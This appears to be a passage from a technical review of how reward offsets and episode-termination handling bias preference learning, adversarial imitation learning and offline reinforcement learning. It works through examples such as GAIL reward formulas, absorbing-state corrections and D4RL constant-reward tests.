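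The −12.7 shows how much damage a wrong zero point can do, but it comes from one fit to one dataset on one map, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Knox and colleagues also tested 100 randomly generated maps with computed preferences, and the partial-return learner again did worse without segments that ended early. With those segments included, it was near-optimal on 73 of the 100 maps after 30 comparisons and 91 after 3,000, while the regret learner was near-optimal on 83 and 96. Much of the partial-return learner's weakness in these tasks therefore came from the lack of comparisons involving segments that ended early. The tests used small grids, reward functions with a handful of weights, and a planner that could compute nearly optimal policies, so they don't measure how large the effect is with neural networks.

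### Judging decisions by their regret

The regret learner did not need the extra pairs because it assumes that people judge segments differently. Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. The regret of a segment is

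$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

and the model predicts preferences from the difference in regret, with the same logistic function as before. The segment with less regret is more likely to win.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two segments from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step. In one, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that either is equally likely to be preferred. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts a 98% chance that the first segment is preferred.

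A constant shift in reward does not cancel under the regret model, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ include all the reward up to the end of the episode and so change by an amount that depends on how long the episode lasts. If each step earned 1 instead of costing 1, the best policy would never enter the goal. An agent that has moved closer to the goal could still turn back, so neither segment would contain a mistake, and the model would predict an even split. A person who reliably prefers the segment that approaches the goal therefore gives evidence that steps are costly, even if neither segment reaches the end of an episode. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons the regret model always identifies the best policies.

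The regret model also fits people's judgements better. On the 1,812 preferences, its average loss is 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for random guessing. The researchers also fitted separate weights to the value of a segment's first state, its partial return and the value of its last state. With the partial return's weight scaled to 1, the first state had a weight of −0.53 and the last state 0.94. The regret model implies −1 and 1 for this task, and the partial-return model implies zero for both. Participants evidently cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way.

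The regret model is harder to use. Its predictions depend on the best policy for the current reward function, which changes every time the fit is updated. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again at each update by estimating the values from a set of precomputed policies, but finding a suitable set may be difficult in complex tasks. The model also assumes that people recognise the best decision when they see it, and Assmus and colleagues object that a person may not know the optimal policy. Their own formula uses an estimate of future return, for which a person needs only a rough idea of how the policy on screen would do if it continued. This estimate also depends on how much of the episode remains, so a constant shift would generally not cancel there either in a task with endings.

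Comparing whole episodes is another option. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories so that labels based on total reward do not conflict with regret. Knox and colleagues show that the total-reward and regret models agree when both trajectories start in the same state and run to an ending in a task without chance events. If the trajectories differ in length, comparing them also gives information about the constant. However, the learner has to work out which of many steps led to each preference.

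### What is the time after an ending worth?

Knox and colleagues describe their zero-reward anchor as a stopgap. The anchor adds an assumption about the task that is not in the preferences, and people may not share it. For example, if finishing a delivery frees the van for another paying job, a person may value the time after the episode ends.

Suppose a person values each ordinary step at $r$ and each step after the episode ends at $v$. A learner that fixes the reward after the ending at zero can match these judgements only by subtracting $v$ everywhere, so it gives ordinary steps a reward of $r - v$. In a task like CartPole, where $r = 1$, a $v$ of 2 would make the learned reward −1, and the agent would drop the pole. That might be right for someone who really has a better use for the time, but it would score badly on a benchmark whose hidden reward stops at the ending.

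This difficulty does not arise with a synthetic oracle, because the hidden reward is zero after termination, so the anchor agrees with the judge. With human judges, that agreement is an assumption that needs testing. The good result on the full set of van preferences suggests that the assumption was close enough for those participants, who had just learned what every event in the task was worth.

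### Later tests of the remedy

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and treats it as a reward. The exact advantage is zero for the best action in every state and negative for any worse action. It is a good reward because an agent can avoid all losses by acting optimally and has no reason to seek or delay an ending for its own sake.

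The learned version again includes an arbitrary constant. If the constant is too high, the agent may find a loop of states with a positive total reward and repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the episode even in tasks where it should continue. The researchers compared this agent with one that chose the action with the highest learned value in each state, a choice the constant cannot affect. The constant was often harmless. Across 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, the two agents performed differently in only 75, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better.

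The same paper tested including steps from the absorbing state as a remedy. On 30 gridworlds, this moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero but not all the way, and the effect grew with the size of the training set. The researchers warn that even then an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced."

People can also learn to judge the way the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants to calculate the partial return of the van's segments. Their choices agreed with partial return 75.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% in a control group. Yet the partial-return learner often failed to find a good policy from these choices. The researchers had built the segments from random actions, without ensuring that the data included the necessary early endings.

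They then added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination in fewer than three steps and the other was still going after three. With these pairs, the partial-return learner reached near-optimal performance more often at every training set size, while the regret learner did about as well as before. Training the judges could not make up for the lack of such pairs. The researchers computed the 50 labels from the true reward, so the improvement does not show how people would judge the time after a delivery.

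Teaching people to judge by regret would avoid the need for such pairs, but the training did not carry over to a new task. Participants trained on the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. Agreement with partial return was 86% among those taught to use it and 60% in the control group. Agreement with regret was 73% both among those taught to use it and in the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired the participants.

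## Do some algorithms favour long or short episodes before they learn anything?

When comparisons don't determine the sign of a learned reward, the formula that computes the reward may do so. Some formulas can produce only positive rewards, which create a survival incentive, and others only negative rewards, which create an early-exit incentive. These incentives exist before the algorithm has seen any data about the task.

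The clearest measurements come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons. Like preference learning, many imitation methods train the agent on a learned reward, and researchers test them in many of the same environments.

### From discriminator to reward

In adversarial imitation learning, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert.

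The agent earns more for steps with a higher $D$, and the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. Ho and Ermon introduced this approach in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Researchers commonly turn $D$ into a reward in one of three ways, shown here with natural logarithms.

| Reward | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
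| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three rewards rise with $D$, so they rank individual steps in the same order. They differ in where they put zero.

A discriminator that has learned nothing might rate every step at 0.5. The agent then receives a constant 0.69 per step under $-\log(1-D)$ and −0.69 under $\log D$. Jena and colleagues used these two constants in their gridworlds.

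The difference form, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, comes from a variant of GAIL called AIRL. It gives zero reward when $D$ is 0.5. But an untrained agent behaves so unlike an expert that the discriminator quickly learns to recognise its steps, so $D$ falls below 0.5 and the reward turns negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents then commonly learn to finish the episode early to avoid further penalties, instead of imitating the expert.

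The meaning of $D$ also varies between papers. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, point out that some papers, including the original GAIL paper, define $D$ as the probability that a step did not come from the expert. A programmer who copied a reward formula between papers with opposite definitions, without adjusting it, would reward the agent for behaving unlike the expert.

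### A third of the expert's score without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform with only the reward's sign to guide it. They trained an agent on Hopper with the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and fixed the discriminator's output $D$ at 0.5 for every state and action, so every step earned 0.69 whatever the robot did. The agent had no demonstrations to learn from, but it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and roughly what the robot earns by standing still.

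The agent also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. But the imitation library's documentation notes that behavioural cloning cannot exploit the ending rule, because it learns from individual transitions rather than episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues had also kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder. They write that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is given full demonstrations.

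This result makes many GAIL scores hard to interpret. On Hopper, a score of 1,000 is no evidence that the agent learned anything from the expert. A score near the expert's 3,000 or so requires more, because the robot has to hop forward. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude more generally that when an agent can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward, it is hard to attribute good performance to the learned reward.

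### Opposite biases in the same algorithm

The bias can differ between two programs that implement the same algorithm. Freire and colleagues found this using the two ten-step tasks on which their preference learner succeeded or failed by chance. In EarlyTerm+, the agent earns +1 per step and should stay for all ten steps. In EarlyTerm−, it earns −1 per step and should leave on the second step, its first opportunity.

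The researchers trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps with each of 15 random seeds. They gave the imitation learners demonstrations from an optimal expert and mostly kept the programs' default settings.

| Program | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, imitation library | Matched the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, Stable Baselines library | Matched the expert | Worse than random |
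| GAIL, code released by Justin Fu | Worse than random | Matched the expert |
| Preference learning | From random to expert, depending on the seed | From random to expert, depending on the seed |

An algorithm can score far below random in EarlyTerm−. Leaving at once returns −2, acting at random averages about −3.9, and staying to the end returns −10. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, staying to the end scores about −3.3. Freire and colleagues cut such scores off at −1 to keep them comparable with other tasks.

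All three GAIL programs had demonstrations that showed exactly when to end the episode, yet each failed one of the tasks. Testing only on EarlyTerm+ would have made Fu's code look broken and the other two look sound, and testing only on EarlyTerm− would have suggested the opposite.

The preference learner had no consistent bias, because the sign of its untrained reward differed from seed to seed. Averaging over seeds would hide this, because a mixture of perfect and useless agents would look like a mediocre algorithm. A preference learner can also have a fixed bias like GAIL's. For example, if its reward model ends in a function that outputs only positive numbers, every run starts with an incentive to prolong episodes.

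### A loop that earns more than the expert

A trained discriminator does not necessarily remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has two ordinary states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a goal $s_g$ that ends the episode. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, then to the goal. Another agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again, then to the goal.

If the discriminator has fully learned to tell these two patterns of behaviour apart, its output for a move is the move's share of the expert's steps divided by the sum of its shares of the expert's and the agent's steps.

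| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | $D$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| $s_2 \to s_1$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2 \to s_g$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards. Those are base-10 logarithms, and the choice of base does not affect the argument because it scales every reward equally. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two returns are

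$$\text{expert: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 = 1.78$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 = 2.44$$

The discriminator correctly gives the backward move no reward at all. The loop still pays, because the agent repeats a move that the expert also makes and delays the goal reward by only two steps. For the expert's route to have the higher return, the rewards would have to satisfy

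$$r(s_1 \to s_2) < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r(s_2 \to s_g)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about 2% of the goal reward, while the move's actual reward is 63%. The expert's route is better only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73. If both moves earned the same reward, the threshold would be 0.618, as in the stalling example from Jena and colleagues.

### Learning what an ending is worth

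Kostrikov and colleagues traced the problem to the absorbing state. Standard code gives it a reward of zero, while the discriminator sets the reward of every other state. Their correction lets the discriminator rate the absorbing state too. They add an indicator to the description of each state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and set all other readings in the absorbing state to zero. They then append absorbing steps to every expert and agent episode that terminates. Write $r_T$ for the reward of the final step and $r_A$ for the reward of the absorbing state. The return from the final step is then

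$$r_T + \gamma r_A + \gamma^2 r_A + \cdots$$

In the looping example, suppose the discriminator assigns 0.5 to the absorbing state and the other rewards stay the same. Each step after the goal then gives a reward of 0.693. The expert's return rises to 69.7 and the looping agent's to 69.0. The expert's return is higher because it starts collecting that reward two steps sooner.

The researchers tested the correction on two tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks on a table. The arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible in one task and push one block against another in the other. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality, which made them noisy and sometimes inefficient. With $-\log(1-D)$ and a zero reward after the ending, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With the learned absorbing-state reward, it quickly learned to imitate the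 demonstrations. These tasks penalise every step, so the survival incentive that had helped on Hopper hurt the agent's performance here.

Newer methods without a separate reward network can have the same bias. IQ-Learn, for example, learns the values of actions directly, and the reward is whatever makes those values consistent with each other. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) showed that a common version of IQ-Learn in effect pushes the reward towards one fixed number on the expert's steps and a lower one on the agent's. If those numbers are +1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a step by the agent that ends the episode has a target of −1, because IQ-Learn sets the value of the absorbing state to zero. If the agent carries on and receives −1 forever, the value is −100. Ending the episode therefore looks much better than continuing, even when the expert would never end it.

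LS-IQ instead assumes that the same reward continues after the ending, which makes the absorbing state worth

$$V(s_A) = \frac{r_A}{1-\gamma}$$

The absorbing state's value is +100 when the expert reached it and −100 when the agent did. The agent's final step now has a target of $-1 + 0.99 \times (-100) = -100$, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues tried a similar closed-form calculation with their learned reward, but found it much less stable. *LS-IQ* fixes the rewards in its formula in advance.

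Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a small task where a point must reach the centre of a square and the episode ends if it enters a forbidden area. Only the corrected version of IQ-Learn reached the centre consistently. IQ-Learn's basic form also did poorly with Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated Atlas robot, where early endings are more common than in the other two tasks. The researchers suspect that the bias explains the poor results on Hopper and Walker2d. LS-IQ did better on many tasks, but it includes other changes to the algorithm, one of which raised performance significantly, so the robot results do not isolate the effect of the endings.

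### When the bias changes which method wins

An uncorrected bias can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. *SQIL* (2019) introduced an imitation method that uses no discriminator and gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the agent's own. Its main experiments compare this method with a corrected version of GAIL, because comparing it with the biased version would be unfair. An appendix reports results for both versions. The table gives success rates in Lunar Lander, where the biased version used $\log D$.

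| Method | New starting positions | Starting positions from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, zero reward after the ending | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, learned reward after the ending | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

From new starting positions, SQIL clearly beats corrected GAIL but loses to biased GAIL. The paper explains that $\log D$ is always negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode quickly, and that landing ends it, so GAIL was "accidentally biased in the right way." Crashing also ends the episode, so the agent probably still needed the demonstrations to learn how to come down safely. Biased GAIL scored slightly above the expert, although the agents' figures are from their best 100 consecutive training episodes.

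The Atari results fit the same explanation, except that the biased version of GAIL used $-\log(1-D)$, which rewards long episodes rather than short ones. Breakout has five lives and Space Invaders three, and the agent received a termination signal each time it lost one. Biased GAIL beat SQIL on Breakout and matched it on Space Invaders, while corrected GAIL lost to SQIL on both. In Pong, where terminations are much rarer, SQIL beat both versions.

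An algorithm can fail even when its bias suits the task. In a racing game played from images, a crash ended the episode, so a survival incentive should have helped. Both versions of GAIL scored below zero, while SQIL scored 704 from the usual starting position, matching the expert. The paper suggests that training a discriminator on images may have been too hard.

### Can a reward of either sign solve the problem?

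Jena and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which leaves the absorbing state at zero and uses a reward that can be positive or negative. They call this a neutral reward function, and they used the difference form from AIRL. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives $R$ for an action that the expert would take and $-R$ for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect $R$. If it alternates between wrong and right actions instead, its return is

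$$R\,(-1 + \gamma - \gamma^2 + \cdots) = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

or about $-0.50R$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. When wrong actions earned zero instead of $-R$, the same kind of stalling was worth $49.7R$. Jena and colleagues report that the neutral reward outperformed existing versions of GAIL in tasks where an agent has to reach a goal, including tasks with several possible endings.

The argument assumes a perfect discriminator and an agent that sometimes acts like the expert. Early in training, nearly all the agent's steps earn a negative reward, so in a task that ends on failure, the agent can easily avoid further negative reward by failing. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight reward formulas on six simulated robot tasks. The table shows results for six of the formulas, used with GAIL and five demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is roughly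 the expert's score.

| Reward | Range | Ant | Bipedal Walker | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Above 0 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| $D$ | 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| $e^D$ | 1 to 2.72 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | Any | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
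| $\log D$ | Below 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| $-1/D$ | Below −1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode lasts the same number of steps, and all six formulas work about equally well. In the other four tasks, a fall or a similar failure ends the episode, and whether the agent learns at all depends on the formula. The neutral reward fails almost completely on three of these four.

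The poor results for $e^D$ show that a positive reward is not enough either. This formula gives 1 for a step the discriminator completely rejects and 2.72 for one it fully accepts, so the agent can collect more than a third of the maximum reward without imitating anything. Wang suspects that this harms early training.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought and that the opposite bias is much more common. The choice of tasks alone could produce that result. None of the six tasks mainly requires the agent to end the episode quickly, so a survival incentive was unlikely to do harm. Such an incentive did a lot of harm in the gridworlds and on the Kuka arm, where reaching a goal ended the episode.

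Whether the neutral reward failed also depended on the learning algorithm. On Bipedal Walker, Wang found that the neutral reward worked very well when he trained the policy with TD3, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. The purely negative $\log D$ failed with all four combinations of methods that Wang tried.

### A comparison of half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while randomly varying over 50 design choices, including the reward formula and whether the absorbing state had a learned reward. Random variation reduces the risk that a result depends on one lucky combination of settings. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly the best result someone could expect after trying 13 random configurations.

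In five of the tasks, a robot's fall or a dropped pen ended the episode early, so longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these five, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas, but only when the absorbing state had no learned reward. Orsini and colleagues infer that much of the learning came from the formula's bias towards long episodes, not from imitating the expert.

The correction also helps to explain Wang's results. When the absorbing state had a learned reward, the difference form did best in every task where a trained agent supplied the demonstrations, and $\log D$ came close behind. Both had failed on Hopper and Walker2D in Wang's experiments, which did not use the correction. Both formulas can evidently support good imitation, so the failures more likely came from the zero reward after an episode ends.

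Some differences remained after the correction. $-\log(1-D)$ fell behind on the pen task and on Humanoid, a simulated human body, but did best with human demonstrations, which came from tasks where a robot hand opened a door or hammered a nail. People could stop these demonstrations whenever they considered the task finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The environment's own reward is highest when the door is fully open, and some people may have stopped just before then. The end of a demonstration can therefore reflect when a person chose to stop, and an agent that learns a value for endings may learn that too.

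### Choosing the sign by hand

Researchers still design rewards around this bias. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) criticises GAIL's positive formula, $-\log(1-D)$, for rewarding near-random behaviour. The formula still gives about 0.13 for a step seven times as common in the agent's behaviour as in the expert's. The paper suggests this contributes to GAIL's unstable training, and proposes a formula that stays closer to zero for such steps. But the new formula's outputs range from 0 to 1, so where the reward after termination is zero, the agent still never gains by ending an episode.

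Two other recent papers adjust the reward's sign to suit the task. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses AIRL to train simulated drivers in episodes that end if a car crashes or leaves the road. It reports that the learned reward is usually negative on average, because the discriminator is usually right, and that a more accurate discriminator gives the drivers less reason to avoid a crash. To correct this, the paper adds an offset to the reward and recalculates it during training to keep the average at a level the designer chooses.

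Robot arms need the opposite adjustment, because their episodes often end when the task is complete. With positive rewards, an arm learns to "stay alive" and never finishes, according to *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026). The paper describes a 2023 method that caps the learned reward and subtracts the cap from the reward at every step, which makes all the rewards negative.

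Both adjustments suit their tasks. But a designer must know whether an ending means success or failure to choose between them, and the agent then receives that knowledge through the reward without it appearing in any demonstration. This is reasonable when building a driving simulator, but in a test of how much an algorithm can learn for itself, it supplies some of what the algorithm is supposed to learn.

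### Does the correction close the leak?

The imitation library's documentation argues that learning a reward for the absorbing state removes the bias but leaves the leak in place, since it only lets all algorithms exploit the information in the ending rule equally. The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), also advises against variable-length episodes, which it says have "confounded prior evaluation."

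The correction removes one part of the leak. If the discriminator is again fixed at 0.5 and also rates the absorbing state at 0.5, every step gives a reward of 0.693, both before and after the episode ends. Every episode then returns $0.693/(1-0.99) = 69.3$, regardless of its length. The constant reward that produced a third of the expert's score on Hopper would no longer favour staying upright.

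Once the discriminator starts to learn, however, the ending rule becomes informative again. In CartPole, for example, an expert that balances the pole for all 500 steps never enters the absorbing state, while the untrained agent enters it in every episode. The discriminator can therefore recognise the agent's failures from the one-bit absorbing-state indicator alone, without learning anything about the pole's angle or speed. It gives the absorbing state a low $D$, so under $-\log(1-D)$ the reward there falls towards zero while ordinary steps still give a positive reward. This again gives the agent an incentive to survive.

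With the correction, the algorithm learns from the demonstrations whether ending an episode is good or bad, so the correction does more than give every algorithm equal access to the leak. In MountainCar, where the expert's episodes end in the absorbing state, the same algorithm could learn the opposite lesson, that ending is good, without any change to its code. This is a proper use of the evidence if the aim is to imitate an expert in a task with real endings. For benchmarks, however, the objection is largely right. The environment's designer has already reduced failure or success to one easily learned signal, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well the algorithm would do without that signal.

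The methods did not perform equally well, though. Corrected GAIL succeeded in 67% of Lunar Lander episodes from new starting positions, and SQIL succeeded in 89%. The correction does not apply to SQIL, which learns no reward function. The reward formulas that Orsini and colleagues tested also kept some differences after the correction. We cannot tell from these scores whether the better methods imitated the expert more closely or made better use of the endings.

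A preference learner could use the same correction by having its reward model rate the absorbing state like any other, so that adding a constant to every reward would no longer matter. But the comparisons would test that rating only if some segments continued past the end of an episode. Otherwise, whether the agent seeks or avoids endings could still depend on the random seed, as it did in EarlyTerm.

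## Does the problem persist when agents learn from recorded data?

In the experiments described so far, the agent learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Episode endings can still reveal the task, because the recordings include them. But the agent can also do well by copying competent behaviour, or by avoiding situations that are missing from the data. Any of these can lead to a good score even when the reward contains no information about the task.

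### Preference learning without interaction

Offline preference learning usually has two stages (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, 2026). First, a reward model learns from comparisons of segments taken from the dataset. Then an offline algorithm trains a policy without any new interaction. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the learned model to replace the original reward at every recorded step. It then compares the resulting policy with one trained on the same data with the true rewards.

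Many of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of datasets from 2020. Its best-known robots are Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. D4RL has several datasets for each robot, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the main types.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour |
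|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial weights |
| medium | A policy with about a third of the expert's performance |
| medium-replay | Everything an agent did in training until it reached the medium level |
| medium-expert | Equal parts medium and expert |
| expert | A fully trained policy |

Researchers usually report a normalised score. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert:

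$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

Hopper's two reference scores are about −20 and 3,234, so an agent that gets about 1,000 points for standing still has a normalised score of 31.

Unlike other agents, an offline agent that overestimates the value of an action missing from the data cannot try the action and correct the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or assign low values to anything outside the data. Both precautions can produce good behaviour whatever the reward is.

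### Replacing the true reward with a constant

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much the reward matters by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training agents on the result. Their main experiments used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. Each score is an average over three random seeds.

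To summarise the damage, they calculated a degradation percentage. Write $T$ for the score with the true reward, $A$ for the average reward, $Z$ for zero, and $N$ for the score of a random policy:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\left(T - \max(A, Z, N),\, 0\right)}{T - \min(A, Z, N)} \times 100\%$$

The numerator is the true reward's lead over the best of the three uninformative alternatives, and the denominator is its lead over the worst. In maze2d-umaze, an agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target, using recordings of trips to random places. The result is

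$$\frac{104.4 - 56.5}{104.4 - 49.5} = \frac{47.9}{54.9} = 87.3\%$$

On hopper-medium, agents trained with the average reward scored 1,192.8, while those trained with the true reward scored 1,152.1. This makes the numerator of the degradation formula negative, so the formula sets degradation to 0%.

| Dataset | Degradation | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
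| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5% | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 |
| hopper-medium | 0% | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 |
| hopper-expert | 0% | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 |

Degradation was at most 1.2% on all five Hopper datasets. Shin and colleagues concluded that many D4RL datasets are unsuitable for testing learned rewards. They set a threshold of 20% degradation and chose five datasets for their main experiments: the two mazes, halfcheetah-random, a traffic simulation and a kitchen task for a robot arm. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, the 2021 workshop version by Shin, Brown and Dragan, used 25%. Going by the later figures, halfcheetah-random would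 not have met it. The researchers also built new tasks, including a modified CartPole.

The same paper lets us compare learned rewards with trivial ones. Shin and colleagues trained reward models on a synthetic oracle's preferences and reported scores on a scale where the random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. The average-reward row shows the earlier results converted to that scale.

| Reward | maze2d-umaze | hopper-medium |
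|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences, with queries on which the reward models disagreed most | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Average reward on every step | 13 | 104 |

Preferences accounted for most of the improvement over random behaviour in the maze, but the Hopper agent would have done at least as well without them, even though the two learned rewards look equally successful.

A low degradation percentage can also mean that the algorithm performed badly even with the true reward. With the true reward, AWR scored only 572 on hopper-expert, where the expert scores about 3,234, so even a poor policy trained with a trivial reward could show little degradation. Results from another algorithm, BEAR, are better evidence that expert data can make the reward unnecessary. On halfcheetah-expert, where an expert scores about 12,135, BEAR scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and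 10,628 with zero reward.

### Endings or imitation?

HalfCheetah never terminates early, so a constant reward creates neither a survival incentive nor an early-exit incentive. The loss of only 2.5% on halfcheetah-medium must have another cause. AWR's formula suggests imitation. The algorithm trains the policy to reproduce each recorded action with the weight

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right)$$

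where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the estimated value of the state, and $\beta$ is a temperature that controls how strongly returns matter. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. Shin and colleagues point out that AWR is then identical to behavioural cloning. On hopper-medium, cloning alone reached 84% of the true-reward score.

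A constant other than zero also gives equal weights if all the recordings from a state continue for the same time. If some terminate earlier, a positive constant gives more weight to the actions that led to longer episodes, and a negative constant does the opposite. Suppose that a CartPole dataset contains two actions from the same state equally often, one leading to the 20-step episode described earlier, with a return of 18.2, and the other to the 500-step episode, with a return of 99.3. At a temperature of 50, the second action gets about five times the weight of the first:

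$$\exp\left(\frac{99.3 - 18.2}{50}\right) \approx 5$$

Episode termination also leaks reward information in recorded data. Since AWR with a zero reward is pure imitation, the gap between its scores with the average reward and with zero reward estimates the leak's effect. On hopper-medium, the average reward scored 24% higher than zero (1,192.8 against 963.6). On halfcheetah-medium, where endings cannot matter, it scored only 2% higher. The average reward also beat zero on the other four Hopper datasets. A survival incentive would produce this pattern, because Hopper's average reward is positive.

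This evidence is weak, though, because each result uses only three seeds. Shin and colleagues repeated the tests with BEAR, BCQ and CQL, and those results agree less well. The next table counts how often the average reward outperformed zero reward.

| Algorithm | Hopper datasets | HalfCheetah datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| BCQ | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| BEAR | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| CQL | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
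| Total | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The totals differ in the expected direction, but individual results vary widely. On hopper-medium-replay, CQL scored higher with the average reward than with zero reward (1,970 versus 564), while BEAR scored lower (659 versus 1,311).

Whether a dataset needs an informative reward also depends on the algorithm. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR lost only 4.6% without the true reward. CQL scored higher than AWR with the true reward (5,603 against 4,138), but fell to 1,145 with the average reward and below zero with the zero reward.

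### Good behaviour from a reversed reward

Imitation cannot explain a policy that performs much better than the behavior in its training data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that training with wrong rewards can produce such policies. They tested three: zero on every step, a random number between 0 and 1 on every step, and the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, and each reported D4RL score is an average over ten random seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

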